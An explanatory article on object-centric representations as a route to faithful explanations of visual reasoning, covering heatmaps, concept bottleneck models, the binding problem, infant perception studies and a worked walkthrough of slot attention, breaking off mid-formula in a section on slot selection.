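# Object-centric representations as a way to explain visual reasoning in machine vision models

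## What are object-centric representations, and what would they explain?

An object-centric representation describes an image as a set of vectors, each meant to stand for one object. A photograph of a dog, a ball and a garden chair would ideally yield three vectors, perhaps with a fourth for the lawn behind them, and a model would use these vectors to answer questions about the photograph. Most vision models do not work this way. Researchers who build object-centric models mainly hope that they will generalise better. In *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) name new combinations of familiar things, unusual images and causal reasoning as the intended gains. Another hope is that, because people describe scenes in terms of objects, a model that computes with objects might explain its answers in the same terms. Whether such an explanation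 would be true of the model depends on how the model gets from the pixels to the answer.

### From an image to one vector

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, a neural network design that begins by cutting the image into square patches. An image of H by W pixels, cut into patches of P by P pixels, gives N = HW/P² patches. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels and patches of 16 by 16, N is 196. The network multiplies the pixel values of each patch by a learned matrix to produce an embedding, a list of numbers that later layers can compare and combine. In the smallest version of the design, each embedding has 768 entries, and a single entry need not have a meaning that a person could name.

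The network then adds a learned position marker to each embedding and passes the sequence through a stack of layers (twelve in the smallest version). In every layer, self-attention updates each patch's vector with a weighted mixture of the others, so the vector for a patch of brown fur comes to reflect the snout two patches away. The stack's output vectors are the patch features.

The network needs a single vector to classify the image. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add one extra vector to the sequence, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and gathers information from all the patches. The classifier receives only this vector. Older convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters over the image, instead average their grid of features into one vector, a step that *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) describes as global pooling. Either way, the dog, the ball and the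 chair are encoded in the same few hundred numbers, and the design doesn't reserve any of them for the ball.

A model can also keep its patch features, which Vo notes designers usually prefer for detailed question answering. *DINOv3* (2025) evaluates a recent encoder by using its patch features for tasks such as segmentation and tracking, without training the encoder further. But patches don't correspond to objects. A dog may cover forty of them, and a patch at its edge may contain fur, ball and grass. Some patch vectors also lose their local content because the network comes to use them to store information about the whole image, so an explanation that relied on the location of such a patch would be misleading. Marouani, Siméoni and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers*, trace this loss of local content back to work from 2023 and try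 to reduce it.

### A set of vectors instead

An object-centric model regroups the features so that, ideally, one vector holds everything about the dog and another everything about the ball. Later stages can then process each entity independently, which *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) contrasts with using a single global vector. Regrouping also compresses the features, and the slot models that Singh and colleagues tested pass 7 vectors to a language model, compared with 196 from the ordinary encoder in the same comparison.

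Two families of models produce such sets. Slot-based models learn to divide the features among a fixed number of interchangeable vectors called slots, usually without labels that mark the objects. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the most widely used mechanism for doing this. Object-proposal models start from a pretrained detector or segmentation model, such as Mask R-CNN or Segment Anything, and treat the boxes or masks it returns as candidate objects.

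### One question, three explanations

Visual reasoning means answering a question about an image by combining several things that the image shows. To answer "Is there a red ball next to a dog?", a model has to detect red, a ball and a dog, and also determine that the ball is the red thing (an attribute) and that it is near the dog (a relation). "Are there two red balls next to the dog?" also requires counting. Researchers test these abilities with visual question answering, in which a model receives an image and a question and returns an answer. Vo lists counting, spatial relations, object recognition and reading text among the skills that the early benchmarks tested.

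Suppose the photograph shows a brown dog on a lawn, with a red ball at its paws and a blue ball farther away. The model answers yes, and someone asks why it gave that answer.

One possible reply is a heatmap, which colours the image according to how much each region mattered to the answer. Grad-CAM, a standard method for convolutional networks, takes the feature maps of a late layer, weights each by how strongly the answer's score responds to it, and adds them up. LIME, which needs no access to the inside of the model, hides different parts of the image, records how the score changes, and fits a simple model to those records. Either might produce a warm blob over the dog's front half and the red ball. The blob would show which regions mattered, but not what about them mattered. *xAI-CV* (Nguyen, Pham and Vo, 2025), a survey of explanation methods for vision, counts this among the main weaknesses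 of heatmaps, because a highlighted region may have mattered as a bird's beak or just as a bright area. Here, the blob doesn't show whether the ball's colour played any part, or whether the model compared the two positions at all. Researchers also disagree about what a heatmap is for. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?", and most existing tests of heatmaps cover only the simpler question.

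Another kind of explanation is a list of concepts with scores for the whole image, such as red 0.9, ball 0.8, dog 0.9 and grass 0.7. A concept here is a property or kind of thing that a person can name. Unlike the heatmap, the list uses words, but it doesn't show where anything is or whether the ball is the thing that is red.

An object-centric model could in principle give a third reply:

| Object | Kind | Colour | Position |
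|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | brown | centre left |
| 2 | ball | red | centre, touching object 1 |
| 3 | ball | blue | far right |

The answer is yes because of objects 1 and 2. A person can check each row against the photograph and see which row would have to be wrong for the answer to be wrong. They can also see from the explanation that object 3, although listed, did not affect the answer.

### Faithful and human-aligned explanations

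The table is easy to read but could still be a false account of the model. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model used to reach its answer, and human-aligned if it uses the units and terms that people use, so that they can follow and check it. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) make a closely related distinction between faithfulness and plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and observe that an explanation can have either without the other.

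Suppose that in the training photographs a lawn nearly always went with the answer yes, and the model learned to answer yes whenever it detects grass. A second network, trained to imitate explanations written by people, then adds the sentence "a red ball is lying beside the dog". The sentence is human-aligned and true of the photograph, but it has nothing to do with how the model got its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg use this sort of text generator as an example. Conversely, a record of every weight and intermediate number in the computation would be completely faithful, but nobody could follow it.

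Plausibility differs slightly from human alignment. "The model answered yes because of the grass" is implausible because grass is a bad reason to say yes. But the explanation is short, uses ordinary words, can be tested with a photograph that has no grass, and in this case is faithful. A developer would want it more than any other explanation. *GLIMPSE* (2025) describes a milder case, in which a real vision-language model answered correctly while its heatmap highlighted the surface and lines of a sports court and people attended to the players. The lines may still have been good evidence for the answer.

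*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) found that training can make a network's heatmaps look right while changing its behaviour much less. The researchers pasted small pictures of clothing onto unrelated photographs and had networks name the garment. In one version, they added a coloured square in the corner whose colour usually matched the right label, and the networks came to rely on it. Other versions used the background or an overall colour tint as the shortcut. They then trained networks with extra objectives that pushed their heatmaps towards the garment. The share of the heatmap that fell on the garment rose by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy rose by at most 1.6 points on average. Training on images that showed only the garment, which changes the evidence without directly adjusting the heatmap, raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points.

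Conversely, heatmaps from the uncorrected networks could score high on faithfulness precisely because they marked the coloured square, which no person would accept as a reason for calling something a shirt. These are small artificial images, and the faithfulness score comes from one kind of test, in which the researchers alter the regions the heatmap ranks highest and check whether the output changes accordingly. Every such test is a proxy, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanation methods, still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem.

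### Post-hoc explanation and interpretability by design

Grad-CAM and LIME are post-hoc methods, which means they compute an explanation after the fact for a model that wasn't designed to explain itself. They are convenient because they work on existing models, but the explanation is a separate computation and may not reflect what the model computed. Nguyen and colleagues cite an experiment in which many heatmap methods gave similar pictures before and after the experimenters replaced a network's weights with random ones. Those pictures can have depended very little on what the network had learned.

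The alternative is to build a model that produces its explanation as a step towards the answer. Teoh, Glocker and colleagues (2025), in *Transparent Visual Reasoning via Object-Centric Agent Collaboration*, did this with objects and compared the result with Grad-CAM and LIME in a user study. Participants consistently rated the object-based explanations as more intuitive and more trustworthy. These ratings are good evidence about human alignment, but participants cannot judge faithfulness because they cannot see inside the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that a method described as "inherently interpretable" needs the same tests as a post-hoc method. Their example is attention weights, which many researchers treated as a built-in explanation until later studies cast doubt on them. Object-based explanations need testing too because, as Singh and colleagues point out, a slot-based model can give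 the right answer from the wrong slot, and accuracy alone will not reveal it.

### The concept bottleneck model

The best-known design of this kind is the concept bottleneck model, which Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived for modern networks. It computes its answer in two stages:

f(x) = g(h(x))

Here x is the image, h gives a score to each concept on a fixed list, and g computes the label from those scores alone. In most versions g is a linear layer, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Koh and colleagues, who use the letters g and h differently, applied this structure to two tasks. They graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the x-rays. On the birds, their best version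 misclassified 19.9% of the photographs, compared with 17.5% for a standard network.

For the question about the ball, let the concepts be red, ball and dog, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 and weights of 1, 1.5 and 2. Then

score = (1 × 0.9) + (1.5 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.9) = 0.9 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.9

If the model answers yes when the total is above 3.2, it answers yes here. The three products explain why, with "dog" contributing most and "red" least. A person can also intervene by changing a score. For example, setting the dog score to zero lowers the total to 2.1 and changes the answer to no. When Koh and colleagues simulated an expert correcting mistaken concept scores in this way, accuracy improved substantially.

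The arithmetic is exact only for g. The first stage, h, is still an opaque network, and a score named "dog" may carry information about other things, which researchers call leakage. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme form of this problem. Many recent concept bottleneck models also compute the concept scores linearly from an image embedding z, so the whole calculation is W_f W_c z, where W_c produces the concept scores and W_f the label. The two matrices multiply into one, so with a long enough list of concepts, the layer with the readable names places no restriction on the model. When Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts with random strings of letters, and then with terms from Roman law, the models still scored above 85% on a set of 100 image classes. They propose adding a nonlinear step inside h, which makes accuracy depend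 on the choice of concepts again.

Even when its scores are accurate, a whole-image list can lead to a wrong answer to the question about the ball. A second photograph might show a dog in a red coat beside a blue ball. Red, ball and dog are all present, so h may well return 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 again. The total would still be 3.9, and the model would wrongly answer yes. Changing the weights would not help, because g receives the same three numbers for both photographs. A designer could add "red ball next to a dog" to the list of concepts, but then h would do all the reasoning and the explanation would only repeat the question. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) instead scores the concepts separately for each detected object, so the red of the coat and the blue of the ball start out in different vectors.

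## Why might objects make better explanations than pixels or whole-image labels?

A table of objects shows locations, as a heatmap does, and names, as a concept list does, and it also records which object each name belongs to. It is a better explanation only if people think in objects and the model computes its answer from the table.

### A heatmap shows where but not what

ColorMNIST is a set of coloured images of handwritten digits. In the training images, each digit from 0 to 9 has its own colour. In the test images, the pairing is shuffled or inverted. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a simple convolutional network on these images. It classified 100% of the training images correctly but only 23% of the test images, so it had mostly learned to go by colour.

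They then used Grad-CAM on a test image of a zero that had the same colour as the training nines and that the network had classified as a nine. The heatmap highlighted the strokes of the zero, which is the part of the image a person would want the network to use. It didn't show that the network had used the colour of those strokes and ignored their shape. To understand the mistake, a viewer needs to know how colours and digits were paired in the training data.

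The coloured corner squares that Dembinsky and colleagues used are a shortcut that is easier to detect and correct, because a heatmap can mark the corner and a developer can penalise the network for relying on it. In ColorMNIST the colour and the shape occupy the same pixels, so no heatmap can separate them, however accurate it is. This also makes the network hard to correct. Stammer and colleagues cite an earlier method that penalised a network's explanations during training and reached only 31% on the inverted version of the data.

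An explanation that lists colour and shape separately would expose the problem, but it wouldn't need objects. Each ColorMNIST image contains a single digit, so a list of concepts for the whole image would work just as well. The argument for using objects applies only to images that contain at least two things.

### A concept list shows what but not which

*On the Binding Problem in Artificial Neural Networks* (Greff, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) uses the example of a red apple and a green pear. Suppose a network has one unit each for red, green, apple and pear. This picture and one of a green apple and a red pear would both activate all four units. The units detect every feature correctly but don't record which features belong together. This is the binding problem, and it is why the list "red, ball, dog" fitted the dog in the red coat as well as the red ball.

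In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) make the loss measurable by describing a scene with two lists of zeros and ones. The feature code F records which features are present anywhere in the image, and the object code O records which objects are present, where an object is a particular combination of features. Anyone who knows O can work out F, but not the other way round. With two colours and two fruits there are four possible objects, and F is (1, 1, 1, 1) whenever both colours and both fruits appear. Seven scenes fit this description: two with two objects, four with three and one with all four. For images that contain all of seven colours and seven shapes, Huang and colleagues put the remaining uncertainty at 47.73 bits, equivalent to choosing among more than 200 trillion equally likely scenes.

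A whole-image concept list is a version of F with scores in place of ones, so it has this gap even when every score is perfect. The model itself may not have the same gap. Huang and colleagues tested this with images of 18 coloured shapes and the encoder DINOv2, the predecessor of DINOv3. They trained small networks, known as probes, to identify the objects in each image from the encoder's output. The best probe recovered 48.5% of the information about which objects were present from the class token, while a probe given the full set of patch features recovered 92.2%. Most of the binding information was therefore available in the patches, but about half was missing from the class token.

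The information that the class token did retain was also hard to extract. A linear probe recovered only 14.3% of it, and 0.8% after the researchers subtracted what could be predicted from the features alone. Many concept bottleneck models compute their scores linearly from one image embedding. If those embeddings behave like DINOv2's class token, a score for the concept "red ball" would mostly reflect how strongly "red" and "ball" each appear in the image.

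Similar evidence comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), researchers gave CLIP the phrase "a green square" and an image containing a red square and a green circle. CLIP's attention was split between the two shapes, each of which matched half of the phrase. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) finds that CLIP's embeddings do contain information about objects, and attributes the errors to the complicated way CLIP combines concepts into objects.

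Larger models that answer questions in words may have their own partial solution. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that vision-language models learn to use position as an index that ties features together, and they trace binding errors to failures of this mechanism. The errors remain common. Huang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which a model described one cell of a grid puzzle by combining shapes from two neighbouring cells. When the experimenters cut the grid into separate images, the model made far fewer of these mistakes. This is fairly direct evidence that separating the parts of a scene helps with binding, although a puzzle grid is much easier to cut up than a photograph.

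Representing objects separately also makes errors easier to diagnose. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines groups of similar things, such as people in different shirts. A model asked about one person's shirt may name a colour that nobody is wearing, or the colour of a neighbour's shirt. A list of colours for the whole image would show the neighbour's colour as correctly detected, but a table with one row per person would show it in the wrong row.

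### Do people divide scenes into objects?

Some of the best-known evidence comes from infants, who cannot yet have learned the names of things. Psychologists show an infant the same event until the infant loses interest, then measure how long the infant looks at a new event. A longer look suggests that the infant finds the new event more different or surprising.

*Principles of Object Perception* (Spelke, 1990) reviews a series of such experiments. In one, four-month-olds watched a rod move behind a block that hid its middle. They then saw either a complete rod or two pieces with a gap between them. They looked longer at the two pieces, as if they had taken the partly hidden rod to be one thing. Spelke explains such results with four principles: an object holds together, has a boundary that separates it from other objects, keeps its shape as it moves, and affects other objects only by touching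 them.

In *Object permanence in five-month-old infants*, Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman (1985) tested whether infants also keep track of objects they cannot see. They got 21 infants used to a screen that swung through 180 degrees like a drawbridge. They then put a box behind the screen, so that the rising screen hid it. The screen either stopped when it reached the box, at 120 degrees, or swung through the full 180 degrees as though the box had gone. The infants looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already seen that movement many times.

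This interpretation is disputed. Bogartz, Shinskey and Schilling (2000), in *Object Permanence in Five-and-a-Half-Month-Old Infants?*, repeated the procedure with more combinations of events and concluded that the infants were responding only to what was new or familiar. Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, pooled 76 studies with 1,899 infants. Infants looked about two seconds longer at unexpected events than at expected ones, a small effect of 0.29 standard deviations. Visual novelty had an effect of similar size, but different factors predicted the two effects, which is evidence against the idea that surprise is only a response to visual novelty. There were mixed signs of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. The 76 studies do not include the 1985 drawbridge experiment, and the analysis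 supports the general method more than it settles the dispute about that experiment.

Spelke reports that three-month-olds treated two stationary, touching objects as one, even if they differed in colour, texture and shape. Young infants relied on movement and gaps in space to tell objects apart, and a photograph has no movement. Adults also use colour, texture and form. The infant studies support the idea that objects are basic to how people think, but they don't show that a photograph divides in an obvious way into objects that a model could find.

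Studies of adults are more relevant to explanation. *Capturing the objects of vision with neural networks* (Peters and Kriegeskorte, 2021) describes experiments in which people who saw a partly covered shape later responded as if they had seen the complete shape, rather than only its visible fragments. It also describes how people select a limited number of objects for more detailed processing. Greff and colleagues put the capacity of working memory at around three to nine objects. A table of forty objects might therefore be no easier to follow than a heatmap, even if every object in it is sensible.

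### Three conditions for a faithful explanation

All of this concerns human alignment. For faithfulness, suppose that a model computes one vector for each of K objects, s₁ to s_K, and then computes its answer y from them:

y = g(s₁, s₂, …, s_K)

An explanation that credits particular objects with the answer is faithful under three conditions.

1. The answer depends on the image only through the object encodings.
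2. Each encoding carries information about its own object only.
3. A person can follow the step from the encodings to the answer.

A model breaks condition 1 if it has another route from the image to the answer. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* describes a model that has one on purpose. It scores the concepts for each detected object and for the whole image, and the final layer uses both to keep information about the scene. If "grass" has a high score for the whole image and a positive weight, the lawn can lead to a yes without any contribution from the dog or the ball. The explanation can still be faithful if it includes the whole image as an extra row, but it leaves out part of the calculation if it shows only the objects.

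Condition 2 can fail even when the model outlines each object perfectly. Self-attention mixes information between patches, so the features inside the ball's outline may already reflect the dog beside it. The model could then answer from the ball's vector alone, and the explanation would attribute evidence from the dog to the ball. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* avoids this by cutting each object's box out of the image and encoding it separately. But a rectangle around a dog also contains some grass, and perhaps part of the ball. Cropping each object and resizing it to a standard size also discards its position and original size. The model would need another source of positions to judge whether the ball is next to the dog.

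The model that Stammer and colleagues built meets condition 1, because it predicts from a table of objects and attributes and nothing else. Condition 3 is harder for it. Its last stage is a Set Transformer, a network that applies self-attention to a set of items whose order doesn't matter, and nobody can read the reason for an answer from its weights. The researchers therefore use a post-hoc method called integrated gradients, which estimates how much each entry z_j in the table mattered:

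importance of z_j = (z_j − b_j) × ∫₀¹ ∂g(b + α(z − b))/∂z_j dα

Here b is a baseline, a table of zeros. The method moves gradually from the baseline to the real table, averages how strongly the answer responds to the entry along the way, and multiplies that average by the entry's total change. The result estimates the importance of a single entry, such as "ball 2, red", where Grad-CAM could only give a region, but the estimate still needs testing.

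A linear layer would be easier to follow, as long as its input still keeps the objects separate. In the example of the dog in a red coat beside a blue ball, the dog's row has red 0.9 and dog 0.9, and the ball's row has blue 0.9 and ball 0.8. If the model takes the highest score for each concept across the rows, it gets red 0.9, ball 0.8 and dog 0.9. A whole-image list would give the same scores, which lead to the same wrong answer about a red ball.

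Together the conditions ensure that the explanation is right about which objects mattered. The attribute names still need separate checks for leakage. The model's reasons can also be bad. An object-based model trained on ColorMNIST might well rely on colour too, and Stammer and colleagues' object-based model did learn shortcuts on CLEVR-Hans, their benchmark of rendered scenes. The table helps because a colour shortcut would appear in it as a high value for colour.

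### Objections

Many visual decisions don't depend on objects. Peters and Kriegeskorte distinguish "things", which people pick out individually, from "stuff", such as textures and materials, which people represent through overall statistics. A hazy shadow across both lungs in a chest x-ray is closer to stuff, since it has no clear edge and no parts to count. Image classifiers can depend on stuff even when the picture shows a thing. Greff and colleagues cite work from 2019 in which convolutional classifiers relied more on texture than on shape. The explanation that such a classifier answered "because of the cat" would mislead a user if the pattern of the fur was enough to produce that answer.

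A designer can give the lawn or the shadow its own row. This makes the account more complete, but a row for a shapeless region adds little beyond what a labeled heatmap shows. For a question like "Is this a kitchen or an office?", a whole-image list may be the better explanation. The argument for objects is much stronger for questions about counting, attributes and relations, where the answer changes if a property is assigned to a different object.

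It is also unclear what should count as an object. A car is an object, and so is its wheel. Greff and colleagues note that philosophers, linguists and psychologists have no agreed definition. In their example of a stack of chairs, someone moving the stack to another room should treat it as one object, someone counting chairs should treat each chair as an object, and someone repairing a chair needs its parts. Spelke's principles don't settle such cases, since a horse and its rider touch and move together. Peters and Kriegeskorte mention the test of grabbing something and seeing what comes with it, but a model that only has a photograph can't do this.

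Greff and colleagues reply that objects only have to be useful building blocks, and that the task should determine their size. This seems right for explanations too. If a model classifies a car as damaged because of its wheel, an explanation that identifies only the car may be true, but the user needs to know about the wheel. In practice, a model that divides an image into objects before it receives the question may choose the wrong size.

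The objection most directly about faithfulness is that familiar units can make a wrong explanation more convincing. Teoh and colleagues' trust ratings cannot rule this out. Like Dembinsky and colleagues, Stammer and colleagues saw a gap between heatmaps and behaviour. They trained a convolutional network on the three-class version of CLEVR-Hans until its heatmaps highlighted the right objects, but its test accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point.

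People can at least test the claims in a table of objects by changing the image. Suppose the table lists a red ball as the basis for the model's answer and a blue ball as unused. Painting the red ball blue should change the answer, and removing the blue ball should not. A heatmap over the red ball would not indicate whether its colour mattered. Researchers can run these tests systematically to measure faithfulness, but a user who sees only the table has to trust it.

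## How does slot attention divide an image into objects?

A model must group an image's patches by object, for example separating a dog from a ball, before it can fill in a table of objects. The slot attention procedure of Locatello and colleagues starts with a few random vectors and repeatedly moves each one towards a group of similar patches.

### One round of the algorithm

The input is a set of N feature vectors, x₁ to x_N, one for each patch or grid position of the image. The output is K slots, s₁ to s_K, where the designer chooses K. Every slot starts as a random sample from the same bell-shaped distribution, whose centre and width the model learns, so any slot can come to represent any object. The randomness is necessary because two slots with identical starting values would receive identical updates and stay identical.

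Three learned matrices translate features and slots into a common space with D dimensions. Each patch gets a key, kₙ = W_k xₙ, for comparison with the slots, and a value, vₙ = W_v xₙ, which is the content a slot can take in. Each slot gets a query, q_i = W_q s_i. The dot product of a key and a query (multiply them entry by entry and add the results) measures how well the patch matches the slot. A softmax then turns the match scores into positive weights:

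A_{n,i} = exp(kₙ · q_i / √D) / Σⱼ exp(kₙ · qⱼ / √D)

Slot attention normalizes the attention weights over the slots, so each patch's weights add up to one. Slots therefore compete for each patch, since a larger weight for one leaves less for the others. Ordinary transformer attention normalizes over the patches instead, so two slots could both concentrate on the dog while none covered the ball. Locatello and colleagues got much worse results when they tried this version.

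The next step normalises over the patches. For each slot, the model takes a weighted mean of the values:

u_i = Σₙ A_{n,i} vₙ / Σₙ A_{n,i}

The division gives a slot that covers a small ball an update on the same scale as one that covers a large lawn.

Finally, a small recurrent network (a gated recurrent unit, or GRU) combines u_i with the old slot, setting how much of each old entry to keep. Another small network refines the result. All slots share the same network weights. The model repeats the procedure with the new slots, three times during training. Locatello and colleagues found that a slot often still covers parts of several objects after the first round, but that slots have specialised by the second. Extra rounds at test time improved the division further, especially in scenes with more objects than the training scenes had.

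### A worked example

Suppose an image has four patches with two features each. Two patches show the red ball and two show the dog. Slot A starts at (0.6, 0.4) and slot B at (0.4, 0.6). To keep the arithmetic short, we leave out the learned matrices and the recurrent network, so each slot moves to its weighted mean. We also multiply the dot products by 10 instead of dividing them by √D.

The first ball patch has a dot product of 0.6 with slot A and 0.4 with slot B. The scores are 6 and 4, and slot A's share is e⁶ / (e⁶ + e⁴) = 0.88. The same calculation gives the other weights:

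| Patch | Features | Weight for slot A | Weight for slot B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | (1, 0) | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Ball | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Dog | (0, 1) | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Dog | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Slot A's weights add up to 2, so its new first entry is

(0.88 × 1 + 0.83 × 0.9 + 0.12 × 0 + 0.17 × 0.1) / 2 ≈ 0.82

Slot A moves to about (0.82, 0.18) and slot B to about (0.18, 0.82). After a second round, slot A is at about (0.95, 0.05), the average of the two ball patches, and it stays there.

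With a factor of 1 instead of 10, slot A's share of the first ball patch is only 0.55. The slots move to (0.54, 0.46) and (0.46, 0.54), then to (0.52, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.52), and both approach (0.5, 0.5), the average of the whole image. In this example, the slots separate only if the factor is above about 2.4. In the full model, the learned matrices can scale the keys and queries up or down, so training affects how sharply the slots divide the patches.

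### Training and masks

Locatello and colleagues trained the model mainly by having it redraw its input. A decoder network turns each slot, separately from the others, into a picture x̂_i and a score α_i for every pixel. A softmax over the slots converts the scores into masks, and the masks blend the pictures into one:

m_i = exp(α_i) / Σⱼ exp(αⱼ)  and  x̂ = Σ_i m_i x̂_i

Training reduces the squared difference between the reconstruction x̂ and the original image. This objective has no term for objects, but slots tend to represent whole objects because the decoder draws each slot separately. It can draw the ball from one slot and the dog from another more easily than it can draw them from two slots that each hold half of the ball and half of the dog.

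On CLEVR6, a set of rendered scenes with up to six simple solids, the masks scored 98.8% on the adjusted Rand index (ARI), excluding background pixels. ARI measures how well two groupings agree on which pairs of pixels belong together, with 0 for chance agreement and 100% for perfect agreement. The masks scored 98.5% on a greyscale version of the scenes, so the model did not depend on colour.

The model produces two masks for each slot. The attention weights A_{n,i} show which patches the slot's content came from, and the decoder's mask m_i shows which pixels were reconstructed from the slot. The 98.8% score is for the decoder's masks. If a classifier computes its answer from the slots, the attention weights are more relevant to explaining that answer, because the decoder isn't used to compute it. Locatello and colleagues also trained a slot attention model without a decoder to predict the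 properties of each object in scenes with up to ten objects. Its attention masks scored 78.0%.

"Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention" suggests using the attention masks for debugging and leaves open how well attention weights can explain a prediction. One difficulty is that the masks show only the weights from the last round. A slot may have covered several objects in the first round, and the GRU can carry over content from that round without the final mask showing it.

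### Slots as clusters

The worked example closely resembles k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters. K-means assigns each point to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats. Soft k-means lets a point belong partly to several centres. Locatello and colleagues noted the resemblance, and Joy, Rasal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clustering in Slot Attention via Particle Dynamics*, examined how much of slot attention it accounts for. They treat the slots as particles that move among fixed patch features, and remove every learned part from the grouping step. What remains is the update from the worked example:

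s_i ← Σₙ w_{n,i} xₙ / Σₙ w_{n,i}  with  w_{n,i} = exp(β s_i · xₙ) / Σⱼ exp(β sⱼ · xₙ)

Soft k-means moves its centres in the same way but computes the weights from squared distances, exp(−β‖s_i − xₙ‖²), where β is the factor that was 10 or 1 above. If all the vectors have length one, the two rules give the same weights, apart from a rescaling of β.

Joy and colleagues compared the versions on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs with hand-drawn object outlines. Each version sorted 196 patch features from a frozen, pretrained encoder into six slots. The main measure, mean best overlap (mBO), matches each hand-drawn outline with the predicted mask that overlaps it most, then averages those overlaps. Overlap is the shared area divided by the combined area.

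| Grouping step | mBO per object (%) | ARI, foreground only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | 38.3 | 18.6 |
| Parameter-free version | 37.4 | 15.5 |
| Soft k-means | 33.5 | 22.2 |
| K-means | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Parameter-free, sum instead of mean | 19.2 | 49.9 |

The parameter-free version came within a point of full slot attention on overlap. In the last row, a plain sum replaces the weighted mean. Slots that attract little weight then shrink towards zero and drop out. In a run on random points, only one of ten slots was still active by the twelfth round. Despite this collapse, the plain-sum version had the highest ARI. The measure ignores the background, and many VOC photographs show only one or a few objects, so a single mask over everything lowers the score very little. A high foreground ARI on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model has separated objects.

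The learned parts matter more in other settings. Locatello and colleagues had tried almost the same simplification on CLEVR6, and the ARI fell from 98.8% to 75.5%. The results probably differ because Joy and colleagues used an encoder whose features already differed from object to object, whereas Locatello and colleagues trained their encoder from scratch along with the slots. Joy and colleagues' analysis covers only one set of photographs and one encoder.

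In both cases, slot attention groups patches with similar features, and these groups need not be objects. Locatello and colleagues write that it "does not know about objects per-se" and might equally cluster colours or regions of the image, depending on the training task. In one of five runs on Tetrominoes, which contains images of simple block shapes, the model divided the image into stripes. Similarity can also favour the wrong grouping in a photograph, because two brown dogs lying side by side may have more similar features than the nose and tail of either dog.

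### When slots and objects don't match

A slot model can spread one object over several slots. Suppose the worked example has a third slot, starting at (0.7, 0.3). With a factor of 10, it and slot A both reach about (0.95, 0.05) after three rounds, and they share the weight of the ball patches. The algorithm has no step to merge them. An explanation based on these slots would list the ball twice, and a count of balls could come out too high. Someone who tested the explanation by deleting one of the two slots might see no change in the answer and wrongly conclude that the ball hadn't mattered.

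Real models behave in a similar way. In *When Slots Compete*, Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) tried to remove objects from images by deleting slots in an image-generating model. Parts of the objects remained because other slots also represented those parts.

Two objects can also end up in one slot. If the worked example had only one slot, it would take all four patches and settle at (0.5, 0.5), which describes neither the ball nor the dog. The binding problem then returns inside the slot, because red, ball and dog are again in a single vector. In one VOC photograph, the standard model that Chatzisavvas and colleagues tested put two people and part of a boat into the same slot.

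When there are more slots than objects, some slots stay empty, which is harmless if the explanation leaves them out. The background is more of a problem. Locatello and colleagues found that slot attention typically spreads a uniform background over all the slots. When they trained five models with extra slots, only one gave the background its own slot. They report that spreading the background did not harm reconstruction or the separation of objects. However, the ball's slot can then also contain information about the lawn, so an explanation could attribute evidence from the lawn to the ball.

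Splitting and merging both depend on the number of slots, K, which the designer usually fixes for a whole data set. In *Adaptive Slot Attention*, Fan, Bai and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of K on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with three to ten scanned everyday objects. With 3 slots, 61% of the pairs of pixels that the model grouped together belonged to the same object. With 11 slots this rose to 88%, but the share of same-object pairs that the model kept together fell from 79% to 71%. Six slots gave the best ARI, 73.2%, although six is too many for a scene with three objects and too few for one with ten.

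### Choosing, selecting and merging slots

Fan and colleagues let the number vary from image to image. Their model, AdaSlot, starts with as many slots as any image should need, and a small network gives each slot a probability of being kept. The decoder leaves out the dropped slots, and the training objective adds a penalty for the expected number of slots kept:

loss = reconstruction error + λ × expected number of slots

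AdaSlot reached an ARI of 75.6% on MOVi-C, slightly better than the best fixed number, without anyone having to find that number first.

Ouyang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *QASA*, object that the two terms of this loss conflict, because extra slots always help reconstruction. They also found that AdaSlot's masks tended to be coarse blobs on photographs. Their own method selects slots by quality. A slot wins a patch if it has the largest weight there, and its quality is the share of its total weight that falls on patches it wins:

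Q_i = Σ_{n won by i} A_{n,i} / Σₙ A_{n,i}

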